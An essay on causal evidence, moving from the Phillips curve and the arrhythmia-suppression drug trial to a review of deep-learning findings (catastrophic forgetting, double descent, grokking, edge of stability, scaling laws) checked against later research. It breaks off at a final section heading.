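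Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had separately predicted the breakdown before it happened. Their models started from individual people and what they expect. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such a breakdown can happen:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

While people expect 2% inflation, actual inflation of 2% goes with 5% unemployment, and inflation of 6% goes with 3% unemployment. An economist who plots many such years will find a neat downward curve. Then the central bank aims for 6% inflation every year. Once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5% despite the higher inflation. If they come to expect 10% and prices rise by 8%, unemployment is 6%, so inflation and unemployment are both high.

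In this model the curve is invariant under surprises but not under a lasting policy, which isn't a clean intervention on inflation because it also changes what people expect. Under Woodward's definition, failing such a test wouldn't count against the curve, but this doesn't help a central bank, whose actual options are policies that people notice. Unlike molecules, people adjust to an experimenter's plans, and networks that behave differently when tested may do so too.

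Wentworth blames the Phillips curve's failure on a lack of gears. The curve also related too few quantities, and a version that included expected inflation could have held up without a full theory of how people make decisions. But economists needed a reason to include it, and models of individual people gave them one. If expectations had barely changed in the years on record, the data would have given no sign that they mattered.

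### A mechanism that misled doctors

Knowing something about the mechanism doesn't guarantee that an intervention will work either. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats, in which a chamber contracts before it has filled. Extra beats can degenerate into chaotic electrical activity and sudden death, and patients who have them are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress extra beats, and doctors prescribed these drugs widely in the belief that they would save lives.

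The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this belief on patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers first gave every patient one of three drugs, encainide, flecainide or moricizine. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only these patients entered the main stage, where the researchers randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

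After an average of ten months, the results for encainide and flecainide were:

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from all causes | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The researchers stopped this part of the trial. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reported in its final analysis that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The researchers still did not know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths. They later stopped the moricizine part too because of excess deaths.

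Every patient in the trial's main stage had already responded to a drug, so a failure to suppress extra beats can't explain the deaths. If extra beats were merely a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them should have made no difference. Since deaths rose, the drugs must have done harm by some other route. Random assignment isolated the effect of taking the drugs but not the effect of suppressing extra beats, so the trial doesn't show that extra beats are harmless.

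Philosophers disagree about what went wrong. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* (Leefmann, 2021) compares two accounts. Jeremy Howick takes the case as a warning against relying on complex and poorly understood mechanisms. Bennett Holman replies that experts had never agreed about this mechanism. Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the idea that extra beats lead to sudden death, thought that only a minority of patients needed treatment. According to Holman, drug-company funding shaped the agenda of a conference where participants settled on the suppression of extra beats as sufficient evidence that a drug worked.

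Holman's history weakens the case against mechanistic reasoning in general, because many doctors seem to have trusted what looked like agreement. But it doesn't justify the inference, because the proposed mechanism described one way the drug affected survival and left out at least one other. Its supporters couldn't have known what was missing without measuring deaths.

The trial established that these drugs killed patients of a certain kind, but the investigators wrote in 1989 that they didn't know whether their findings applied to other patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) criticises later doctors for extending the findings to many other heart conditions without direct evidence. Without knowing why the drugs killed these patients, doctors had little basis for deciding who else was at risk.

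### Whether causal claims need both kinds of evidence

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that, to establish a causal claim, medicine normally needs to show that the supposed cause and effect are correlated, even after allowing for other causes, and that a mechanism accounts for the correlation. One of their arguments is that correlations can arise from chance, biased data or a common cause, and evidence of a mechanism helps rule these out. The other is that doctors use causal claims both to predict the effects of treatment, which requires a correlation, and to explain illness, which Russo and Williamson think requires a mechanism.

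The arrhythmia case is consistent with this thesis. Before the trial, doctors had a partial mechanism and a correlation between extra beats and death, but no established correlation between taking the drugs and surviving.

Smoking is a harder case for the thesis. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer and proposed ways to discourage smoking, although researchers had not yet established how smoke produces tumours. Donald Gillies responded to such cases by weakening the thesis to require only a mechanism that is plausible given background knowledge, even if nobody has confirmed it.

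Alex Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, goes further and argues that waiting for a mechanism is a bad method for causal inference. He also observes that finding a way stress *could* damage health doesn't show that it does so in any particular population. But he keeps a role for mechanisms in the meaning of causal claims. For him, "smoking causes cancer" means that some underlying mechanism exists, whether or not anyone has identified it.

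Some defenders of the thesis reply that population studies can themselves be evidence that a mechanism exists. If so, the thesis requires much less than a gears-level model. Nobody doubts that some mechanism connects a change in a deep network's training to a change in its behaviour, since every step of the computation can be inspected. The thesis would therefore restrict what developers can establish by experiment only if it required them to identify the mechanism, and the case of smoking suggests that this requirement is too strict.

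### What developers would need from linked findings

Developers set the learning rate directly. In the narrow valley described earlier, training diverged at any rate above 0.02. A developer could repeat that experiment many times and get the same answer, but the finding would be as shallow as Haavelmo's, because the threshold depends on the valley's curvature. If the largest curvature were 400 instead of 100, even a rate of 0.019 would multiply the error in the steep direction by −6.6 at every step.

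A better rule for valleys of this shape is that the learning rate must be below 2 divided by the largest curvature. This gives a limit of 0.02 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. Researchers can estimate the curvature, so they can use any finding about what raises or lowers it to work out which learning rates are safe. In a real network the curvature can change during training, so the developer would have to measure it again.

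Linked findings can guide a choice such as which learning rate to use if experimenters have changed the relevant quantity themselves. A survey of published networks might show that those trained with low learning rates perform better, but the reason could be that more careful teams choose lower rates and also prepare their data better. The experiments also have to resemble the planned change. Someone who plans to change the learning rate and the data together needs to know whether and how the two interact.

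The choice of outcome to measure matters as much as the choice of intervention. The arrhythmia drugs suppressed extra beats, as earlier studies had found. A developer who adjusts training to improve a test score has evidence about the score, but needs separate measurements to tell whether the change also improves what the score is supposed to represent.

A chain of findings also requires each finding to hold under the conditions in which someone uses it. When William Thomson extended his brother's method to other liquids, he wrote that Regnault's measurements of steam would give the right answer only if the liquid's freezing point lay within the range of temperatures Regnault had covered.

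## The evidence set for deep networks, checked against later results

*Evidence Sets* uses papers that were chosen by judgement, without a systematic search. They come from three areas of machine learning that seemed most relevant to AI safety: pretraining and fine-tuning, generalisation, and adversarial robustness. *Pretraining* is a network's first, broad training on a large body of data, and *fine-tuning* is later training on a narrower task. *Adversarial robustness* is a network's ability to give the right answer when someone alters an input to fool it, often by changing an image in ways too small for people to see.

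Each finding received two ratings, one for whether the effect is real and one for what happens to it as networks grow, with low, medium or high confidence. To qualify, an effect had to persist or strengthen as networks grew. The author applied this rule loosely, since two entries are rated "unknown" on both and were included because they would matter if true.

One of the two uses the author had in mind for the list was testing theories of inductive bias, because a fully developed theory should explain everything on it. For example, networks trained first on random labels and then on the correct ones fit the correct labels perfectly but did badly on new data. This rules out any theory on which gradient descent always finds solutions that generalise.

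The other use of the list is to check arguments about safety. Evan Hubinger, who mentored the author, had suggested that developers write a "training story", which says what kind of network they want and why they expect training to produce it. An entry on the list might refute that expectation. For example, the author had come across a proposal to keep AI systems reliable by continually updating them as conditions change, and objected that networks trained on new data tend to lose what they learned earlier.

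The full list has 14 entries. The ratings below are those the author gave to the findings behind each one:

| Entry | Real? | As networks grow (confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets leave out much of the world's complexity | Definitely | Doesn't depend on the network |
| Pretrained networks may rely on surface patterns that work on average but fail in hard cases | Seems so | Persists (low to medium) |
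| Probes can report properties that a network doesn't encode | Seems so | Persists (medium) |
| Networks lose old skills when trained on a new task | Definitely | Persists (high) |
| Networks can fit any labels, yet ordinary training finds solutions that generalise | Definitely | Stronger (high) |
| Altered training can find solutions that generalise badly | Seems so | Persists (medium) |
| Networks memorise and generalise with the same weights | Seems so | Persists (medium to high) |
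| Double descent | Seems so | Stronger (medium) |
| Randomly thinned networks do about as well as full ones | Seems so | Perhaps stronger (medium) |
| Simplicity comes from the architecture and starting weights, with little help from gradient descent | Unknown | Unknown (low) |
| Networks can change strategy abruptly | Unknown | Unknown (low) |
| Robust networks use different features, closer to people's but less accurate | Definitely | Persists (medium) |
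| Brittle features make networks fail on unfamiliar data | Seems so | Persists (medium) |
| Robustness needs larger networks | Seems so | Persists (medium to high) |

### Catastrophic forgetting

The two-weight neuron from earlier shows how a network forgets. After training on inputs 1 and 2 with the correct answer 5, its weights were 1 and 2. If we then train it only on a new example, with inputs 2 and 1 and the correct answer 10, its output starts at 4, so gradient descent raises both weights, w₁ twice as fast as w₂, and stops at 3.4 and 3.2. The neuron now gives the right answer on the new example, but it gives 9.8 instead of 5 on the original one.

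Weights of 5 and 0 would have fitted both examples, so the neuron had enough capacity. It forgot because nothing in the second round of training depended on the first example. *Evidence Sets* gave the same explanation for large networks and concluded that making them larger wouldn't solve the problem.

Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues, 2013) found that it still occurred in modern networks. Dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random, gave the best compromise between remembering the old task and learning the new one.

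In the comments on *Evidence Sets*, the writer Gwern asked how the author could be so confident that forgetting persists at scale, and cited a then-anonymous conference submission. It later appeared as Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. They pretrained image classifiers on about 14 million pictures, then trained each one first to distinguish aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and then to distinguish dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. A network with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first task while learning the second, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent.

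An earlier network without this pretraining lost close to 40% on similar tasks, which is still less than the complete loss of predictive power that the entry describes.

The author replied that most of these experiments gave the network a separate output layer for each task and told it which one to use. With that information, a developer could avoid forgetting altogether by saving a copy of the network after every task. But Ramasesh and colleagues also ran a test with a single output layer. The categories stayed the same while their contents changed, so "aquatic mammals" might mean beavers and dolphins at first and otters and whales later. Size and pretraining largely prevented forgetting in this test too.

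The largest pretrained network lost an average of 1.8% per task over a sequence of ten tasks. This answers much of the objection, but the author's idea of a realistic test was harder, with thousands of new classes arriving over hundreds of rounds.

Larger networks forgot less only if they were pretrained. When trained from scratch, they forgot roughly as much as smaller ones. Ramasesh and colleagues suggest that larger pretrained networks forget less because their activations for different classes are closer to being at right angles.

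The two-weight neuron shows why angles matter. Draw each example's inputs as an arrow, and let θ be the angle between the arrows. Suppose, as above, that some pair of weights would fit both examples. Once the neuron has learned the first one, any remaining error in its weights is at right angles to the first arrow. The size of the correction for the second example is then proportional to sin θ, and the share of it that disturbs the first answer is proportional to cos θ, so

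forgetting ∝ sin θ × cos θ

This is zero at 0°, where there is nothing left to learn, and zero again at 90°, where learning one example doesn't affect the other. It is greatest at 45°. The two examples above are about 37° apart, which is close to the worst case. Real networks also forget most when the two tasks are moderately similar, according to *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020).

Later evidence on size is mixed. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports that networks with more neurons per layer forget less. But *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that one such benefit disappeared with longer training and argues that the effect of size depends on how much a network changes its internal features as it learns. In *RL's Razor* (2025), networks of every size tested became accurate on science questions only by losing a substantial part of their earlier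 abilities.

The length of pretraining may also matter. Ramasesh and colleagues found no case in which longer pretraining made forgetting worse, but Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that it did in language models. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes this effect to developers' habit of lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which leaves the network in a more sharply curved part of the loss landscape. If fine-tuning then moves a weight by 0.1, the pretraining loss rises by about ½ × curvature × 0.1², which is 0.005 for a curvature of 1 and 0.5 for a curvature of 100.

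In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tested nearly 30 language models on 12 public benchmarks before and after further training, to measure how much forgetting developers' ordinary methods cause. They counted individual questions because averages can hide losses. Suppose a network gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right before the training and 70 afterwards. It may have lost 15 right answers and gained 5. Some of the 15 would have been lucky guesses. The study's formula gives 20 ÷ 3 × 0.3, or 2, which leaves 13 forgotten.

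By this measure, most common methods caused low to moderate forgetting, and larger networks usually forgot less. Some networks trained on narrow sets of programming problems forgot much more, but part of the apparent loss came from answers that weren't in the required format, so those networks may still have had the knowledge.

However, Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, still found forgetting in language models with up to 12 billion weights. By freezing different parts of smaller models during training, they traced much of it to the weights that score rare words and word fragments as candidates to come next in a text. When the new data seldom contain a word, its weights drift. A one-line change to the training algorithm removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, but repairing the same weights afterwards recovered less than 5%.

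The author was therefore right that forgetting occurs and that size alone doesn't eliminate it. But large pretrained networks don't "lose all predictive power", and high confidence that scale makes no difference was unjustified.

### Shuffled words and what probes detect

In one of the most surprising findings on the list, experimenters shuffled the words within every sentence of a large body of text, in some versions keeping neighbouring pairs together, and pretrained a language model on the result. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. It did far better than a model without pretraining, and about as well as one pretrained on normal text.

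The experimenters checked whether the network had worked out the original word order by testing how well it predicted the next word in normal sentences, and it did poorly.

They also used *probes*, small classifiers trained to detect a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's activations. Probes found plenty of grammatical information in the network pretrained on shuffled text, sometimes more than in the normal one. The author concluded that a probe's success shows only a correlation with the property, and that a probe might succeed even when the network doesn't encode the property. For example, "chased" is nearly always a verb, so a probe could label it correctly without any information about the sentence. The author suspected that other tools for looking inside networks have similar weaknesses.

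Image classifiers also benefited from pretraining on fractal patterns. Together, these results led the author to a broader hypothesis that surface patterns that mean little to people may be enough for most cases and fail only in unusually difficult ones.

The tests may be part of the explanation. When other experimenters shuffled the words only in the test sentences, networks still did well, and the author thought this probably meant the tests were too easy. The author thought that shuffling the pretraining text largely removed this problem. But a network pretrained on shuffled text is still evaluated with the same kinds of test. If those tests barely depend on word order, they are unlikely to reveal an advantage from normal pretraining.

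In *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It* (2022), Abdou and colleagues found that this was part of the problem, since other language tasks did require word order. They also found that the networks pretrained on shuffled text had kept some information about the original order, partly because the earlier experimenters had shuffled whole words before splitting them into fragments, so each word's fragments stayed in sequence. Some of what the probes detected may therefore have been real.

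The warning about probes is still reasonable, because a probe's success alone can't distinguish between these explanations. But the experiment was weaker evidence for the warning than it looked, because the shuffling left some of what it was supposed to destroy.

### Double descent

Statisticians traditionally expected a model's error on new data to fall as the model grew, then rise once it was flexible enough to fit the noise. In *double descent*, the error peaks at about the size where a network can only just fit its training data, then falls a second time as the network gets larger. The author says longer training has a similar effect.

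A small calculation makes it less strange. Suppose the true rule is x₁ + 2x₂. One training example has inputs 1 and 2 and the correct answer 5. The other has inputs 1 and 2.1 and a recorded answer of 5.3, which should be 5.2. The task is to predict the answer for new inputs 2 and 1, for which the true answer is 4.

A model with one weight, which uses only x₂, can't fit both examples. Its best fit is a weight of 2.51. A model with two weights can fit both, but only with weights of −1 and 3. It can fit the wrong answer only by using the tiny difference between the two examples, so an error of 0.1 in the data becomes an error of 3 in the prediction.

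With a third input that is 1 for the second example and 0 otherwise, many sets of weights fit both examples. The set with the smallest norm is about 0.996, 2.002 and 0.100. The third weight absorbs the recording error, and the other two are nearly correct.

| Weights | Prediction (true answer 4) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.51 | 1.49 |
| Two | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Three | 3.99 | 0.01 |

The third input is a convenient choice, since it marks exactly the example with the wrong answer. But the calculation shows how a larger model can memorise an error without spoiling its other answers, as the entry on memorising and generalising with the same weights also describes.

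The peak depends on how the model is trained. If the two-weight model minimises the squared errors plus 0.01 times the sum of its squared weights, the weights become 0.81 and 2.11 and the prediction is 3.74, so a very mild penalty removes most of the extra error. A developer who knows only that double descent "seems real" can't tell whether to expect a peak in a particular case.

Wilson counts double descent among the effects that aren't unique to deep networks. That seems right, since the example above uses only linear models. This makes double descent more secure as a regularity, but less informative about what is special in deep learning.

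### Where the preference for simplicity comes from

In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021), Mingard and colleagues argued that training adds little inductive bias of its own, a claim the author marked as "major if true". (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, uses a random selection of the examples at each step.) Random weights already tend to produce simple functions, because many more weight settings express a simple function than a complex one. On this view, training roughly picks one of the functions that fit the data, with probabilities (the *prior*) set in advance by the architecture and the starting weights.

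A simple example is a neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and no otherwise. Both weights come from the same bell curve centred on zero, and the case where both inputs are 0 is ignored. The neuron always outputs yes if both weights are positive and always outputs no if both are negative, and each of these has a probability of one quarter. Four more complicated rules, such as "yes whenever the first input is 1", have a probability of one eighth each. The prior therefore gives the two simplest rules the highest probability.

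Suppose the only training example is "both inputs on, answer yes". Half of the random neurons that fit it always answer yes. Gradient descent with a target output of 1 changes both weights equally until they add up to 1, so the difference between them stays the same. If the starting weights come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about 52% of runs produce a neuron that always answers yes, close to the 50% from random sampling. With a standard deviation of 0.1, practically every run does. So gradient descent can closely match random sampling or add a strong bias, depending on the spread of the starting weights.

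Mingard and colleagues compared trained networks with an approximation to random sampling, since real sampling would take far too long, and found that the two gave similar functions. *Evidence Sets* gave two reasons for scepticism. Other proposed measures of generalisation had looked good until researchers tested them more rigorously, and experiments with simple multi-layer linear networks had already shown that gradient descent has a definite bias of its own.

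Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, also warn that the weights gradient descent finds need not be the most probable ones in the Bayesian sense. They describe a theory in which Bayesian inference prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + λ × ln n

where n is the number of training examples and λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.02 and a λ of 10, and a perfectly accurate one has a λ of 30. With 1,000 examples the scores are 89 and 207, so the simple, slightly wrong solution wins. With 100,000 examples they are 2,115 and 345, and the accurate one wins easily.

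If training behaved this way, the preference for simplicity would depend on the amount of data as well as on the prior. But the theory is about Bayesian inference, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesize that gradient descent follows the same preferences. "Unknown" is still a fair rating for the general claim.

### Sudden shifts and the entry the author withdrew

Another entry in the original post was that a single update changes a network's behaviour only slightly. If so, people wouldn't need to worry that one training step could switch an advanced system from one strategy to a very different one. The author gave no evidence for the entry and included it because it seemed intuitive.

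Gwern thought it was obviously wrong, and gave four arguments:

- Small causes often have large effects in physics, as when one snowflake starts an avalanche. Researchers often describe neural networks as being on the edge of chaos.
- Adversarial examples show that a tiny change to an image can completely change a network's output. An update can change every weight at once, so there is no reason to expect it to be gentler.
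- Choices are discrete. If a system rates two actions at 0.4999999 and 0.5000001 and takes the higher one, a minute change reverses what it does.
- People deliberately build networks that change their behaviour drastically in response to very little. A few words in a prompt can do this in a language model, and some training methods aim for weights from which one small update produces a specialist in a new task.

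The author accepted most of this and moved the entry to a section headed "Mistakes", but replied that the final argument was less relevant because responding differently to different prompts isn't the same as being changed by training. The author also wanted to define a sudden shift by the probabilities behind a choice. An update that raised the probability of a terrible action from 0.9% to 51% would count as a sudden shift, but one that changed the choice between two almost equally likely actions would not.

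Gwern's arguments are enough to refute a general assurance that abrupt changes can't happen, but they don't show how often ordinary updates cause them.

The author replaced the withdrawn entry with *grokking*, which a group at OpenAI had reported after training small networks on tables of modular arithmetic. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 60 + 50 modulo 97 is 110 − 97, or 13. The group trained each network on part of a table and tested it on the rest. In their best-known example, division modulo 97, the network had memorised its half of the table within about 1,000 steps but still failed on the other half, where its accuracy became nearly perfect only after close to a million steps.

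Someone who stopped training at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network had overfitted and would never learn the rule. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah suggested that gradient descent quickly finds a function that memorises the data, then moves more or less at random until it reaches the function that generalises, and stays there. Interpretability researchers have since worked out the computation inside networks of this kind, and their work gives a much better basis for explaining the change.

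Grokking doesn't quite contradict the withdrawn claim, which was about a single update. A change that takes many thousands of steps can look sudden in a run of a million, so the network could move from one strategy to another even if each update is small.

It is also unclear how widely grokking occurs. In *All of bayesian_kitten's Comments + Replies*, bayesian_kitten pointed to a video with apparent examples in large language models. Gwern replied that the abrupt improvements there weren't necessarily grokking, and warned against lumping different effects together too early. For example, performance can jump between smaller and larger networks without any single network improving suddenly during training.

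### How interconnected the entries are

The withdrawal tests the claim that the evidence set is interconnected. The author removed an entry and added one that pointed in nearly the opposite direction, and none of the others had to change. Similarly, if the author had seen later results on forgetting in time, only the rating for that entry would have changed. Valentine's standard is that a model has more gears if more follows from its failure, and by that standard these entries have very few.

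Some entries are more closely related. One of the papers on robustness separated image patterns that people recognise from brittle ones they can't see. Networks trained only on the brittle patterns still did well on ordinary images, although the training set looked like noise to a person. The author suggested that pretraining on shuffled text or fractals might also work because the network learns patterns that are useful and common but meaningless to people.

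The connection is interesting but weak. If the image experiment turned out to be flawed, the shuffled-text results would be just as reliable, and only the suggestion of a common cause would lose support. A common cause would be more useful if it predicted something new. For instance, networks that rely more on surface patterns in text might also be easier to fool with altered sentences. Someone could measure both, as Cronbach and Meehl did with their hypothetical measures of anxiety.

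The link between robustness and double descent is stronger because both entries involve the size a network needs to fit its data. If robust training requires a larger network, and test error peaks where a network can only just fit the data, then robust training should move the peak to larger networks. The author drew this conclusion and thought the shift could be very large for language. Neither entry alone implies it, just as neither of the old gas laws gave the pressure in the rigid container. If an experiment found that the peak hadn't moved, then either robust training doesn't require a larger network or test error doesn't peak where a network can only just fit the data.

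A commenter challenged the entries on robustness. He bet that adversarial examples come from noisy internal activations, and that networks with few neurons active at once would filter out the noise. The author answered that networks already cope well with random noise, and that resisting an attacker who looks for the worst case is a different problem. If the commenter were right, robustness might not need larger networks, and there would be no reason to expect the double descent peak to move. Double descent under ordinary training would be unaffected.

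In grokking, networks trained on small arithmetic tasks generalize better when training continues after they fit the data perfectly. This shouldn't happen systematically if training simply picked a function at random from those that fit the data, according to fixed prior probabilities. So either the claim about the prior fails for these tasks, or it needs an account of how long training takes to reach the more probable functions.

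In the discussion about forgetting, Gwern pointed out that developers of large language models typically showed their networks each text only once and had never run out of text. Such a network may never fit its training data perfectly. The author called this a "tremendously important crux" and admitted that, if it was correct, the field might have to abandon many intuitions, including the one about forgetting.

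Double descent, the existence of bad solutions that fit perfectly, and the success of randomly thinned networks are all findings about networks with enough capacity to fit all their training data. If the largest networks don't fit all of theirs, these findings could all be true and still not apply to them. One fact about how developers train networks would then limit several entries at once, which is a kind of interconnection, but the post never lists the conditions under which each entry holds.

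The author had doubts about the proposal too. The predictive power of evidence sets was "unclear", and might be low for the properties that training stories are about. For example, a developer who read the entry on forgetting in 2021 would have known to expect some loss from fine-tuning, but not whether it would be half a percent or 40%. The author also noted that compiling evidence sets is hard to automate, unlike some methods of examining weights and activations.

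## Laws of training and scaling, and how far they form a theory

The entries in *Evidence Sets* barely depend on one another. Findings about how training proceeds, and how a network's loss falls as the network grows, are better connected, because many of them are equations that share quantities such as the learning rate, the curvature of the loss and the amount of training data. If regularities about deep networks are starting to form a theory, the best evidence should be among these findings.

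### The stability limit

In the narrow valley described earlier, the curvature was fixed and it limited the learning rate. The same calculation gives a limit on the curvature when the learning rate is fixed. Let S be the curvature, η the learning rate and ½Sx² the loss, so that the slope at x is Sx. Each step of gradient descent gives

new x = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

The weight approaches the minimum only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1. For a positive S, this means that S must be below 2/η, which is 20 when the learning rate η is 0.1. Above this limit, x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step.

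The loss of a real network curves differently in different directions, and the curvature changes as the weights move. *Sharpness* is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. The traditional explanation of why training works is that the sharpness stays below 2/η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) checked this by measuring the sharpness throughout training. They used full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step.

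One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned to classify 5,000 small photographs. At a learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness rose through almost all of training but never reached the limit of 600. They call this rise *progressive sharpening*. At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200. The weights then swung back and forth by growing amounts, as the formula predicts, and the loss jumped after about 215 more steps.

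But training didn't diverge. The sharpness hovered at or just above the limit, and the loss kept falling, though unevenly. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the *edge of stability* and found it in a wide range of architectures and tasks.

They also changed the learning rate partway through a run, from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only when it reached the new limit. Other experiments added *momentum*, which carries a share β of each step into the next. For a simple valley, the theory gives a limit of (2 + 2β)/η for the standard form of momentum and (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) for a variant named after Nesterov. With a learning rate of 0.01 and β of 0.9, these limits are 380 and about 136. In the experiments, the sharpness levelled off at the predicted limit for each algorithm.

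This is a much stronger regularity than a correlation across published networks, because the formula still held when the experimenters changed the learning rate and the algorithm. It also corrects the rule that developers can measure the curvature and then choose a safe learning rate, because in these experiments the curvature depended on the learning rate. In one network, the curvature, measured as sharpness, rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when training took extremely small steps. A developer who treated that peak as unavoidable would keep the learning rate below 0.0009 and train far more slowly than necessary.

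The finding doesn't fully carry over to training on random batches of examples, which is what developers nearly always do. The sharpness then doesn't settle at a fixed value, although the learning rate and batch size still strongly affect it. Progressive sharpening is also weaker in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. The 2021 experiments didn't show why it happens, or why training doesn't diverge at the edge of stability.

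### Why training survives at the edge

The formula for the limit assumes that the curvature stays the same while the weight oscillates. Later researchers dropped this assumption. A made-up loss with two weights, x and y, illustrates what they found:

loss = ½yx² − ½y

Here y is the curvature in the x direction. The second term lowers the loss as y rises, so it stands in for progressive sharpening. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent gives

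new x = (1 − 0.1y)x

new y = y + 0.05(1 − x²)

While x is small, y rises by about 0.05 per step. When y passes 20, x starts to change sign and grow. Once x is above 1 or below −1, y falls (by 0.15 per step at x = 2), so the oscillation reduces the curvature that caused it. When y drops below 20, x shrinks again and the cycle restarts.

In a real network several directions can oscillate at once, and their exact motion may be chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore average over the oscillations. In the example, the average of x is about zero, but the average of x² isn't, and x² is what pushes y down. For y to stay near 20, x² has to average 1. The same argument for a real network gives the average squared size of the oscillation, σ², and a smooth path that they call the *central flow*. With one unstable direction,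 the weights along this path move in the direction

−(gradient of the loss + ½σ² × gradient of the sharpness)

The derivation is informal but yields numerical predictions. On several practical architectures, the real weights stayed close to the central flow over long stretches of training. The standard smooth approximation, which leaves out the sharpness term, drifted from them once training reached the edge of stability. The theory also predicted the average size of the oscillations. Cohen and colleagues derived similar flows for RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each weight.

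This account of training is gears-level by both of the earlier criteria. Its quantities constrain one another tightly, and anyone who records the weights can check its claims about them. But it simplifies only the motion, by averaging out the oscillations, and still has to track every weight. It assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it, and it covers only full-batch training. It also describes how the weights move but doesn't explain what the trained network computes.

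### Two scaling laws that disagreed

*Scaling laws* relate a network's final loss to its size, the amount of data and the computation used in training. Simon and colleagues describe how, within a family of similar architectures, the loss on new data falls as a power law in these quantities. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by ten always multiplies the other by the same factor.

The compute needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its size times the amount of text, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must trade one against the other. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) concluded that the best size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of text as compute to the power 0.27. *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) put both exponents close to 0.5. With 100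 times as much compute, a developer following the 2020 law would train a network about 29 times larger on 3.5 times as much text, while one following the 2022 law would increase both tenfold.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion *tokens* (words and pieces of words). It outperformed Gopher, an earlier model from the same company with 280 billion weights, which had been trained on 300 billion tokens at about the same cost. The difference between the exponents therefore had a large effect on how good a model the company could train for the same money.

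Two studies in 2024 traced most of the discrepancy between the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws to mundane details. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed to how Kaplan and colleagues counted weights. They had left out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and had studied fairly small networks, in which this table holds a large share of the weights.

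Suppose a small network has 26 million weights in its embedding table and 19 million elsewhere, and a large one has 205 million and 6.4 billion. Counting all weights, the large network is about 150 times as big, but without the embedding tables the ratio is about 340. Leaving the tables out therefore makes the best network size appear to grow faster than it does.

Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's law in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and then made three corrections. They counted the computation in the network's last layer, shortened the warm-up period during which the learning rate rises from near zero, and tuned the training algorithm separately for each model size. Their results then agreed closely with Hoffmann's.

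The power-law form survived the episode, and experimenters could find out why the exponents differed, so the episode is less damaging to scaling laws than it may seem. But an exponent that changes with warm-up length is a shallow regularity in Woodward's sense. Both groups had fitted their data well, so the quality of the fit did not reveal this dependence.

A link between two laws did expose another mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss in terms of the number of weights N and the number of tokens D:

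loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E, A, B, α and β are constants. If the budget fixes N × D, the best N is the one at which training a slightly larger network on slightly less text leaves the loss unchanged. This happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the best size grows as the budget to the power β/(α + β). The published values of α and β, 0.34 and 0.28, give an exponent of 0.45. Two other methods, which located the best size more directly, had given about 0.5.

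Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the fit was faulty. Their own values, about 0.35 and 0.37, give an exponent of 0.51. A reader of Valentine would hope for this from linked regularities, since two ways of calculating the same exponent disagreed and the cause was an error.

Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law. Simon and colleagues report that no framework can reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks. The proposed explanations are mostly based on structure in the data, but the architecture and training algorithm may matter too.

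### From loss to useful abilities

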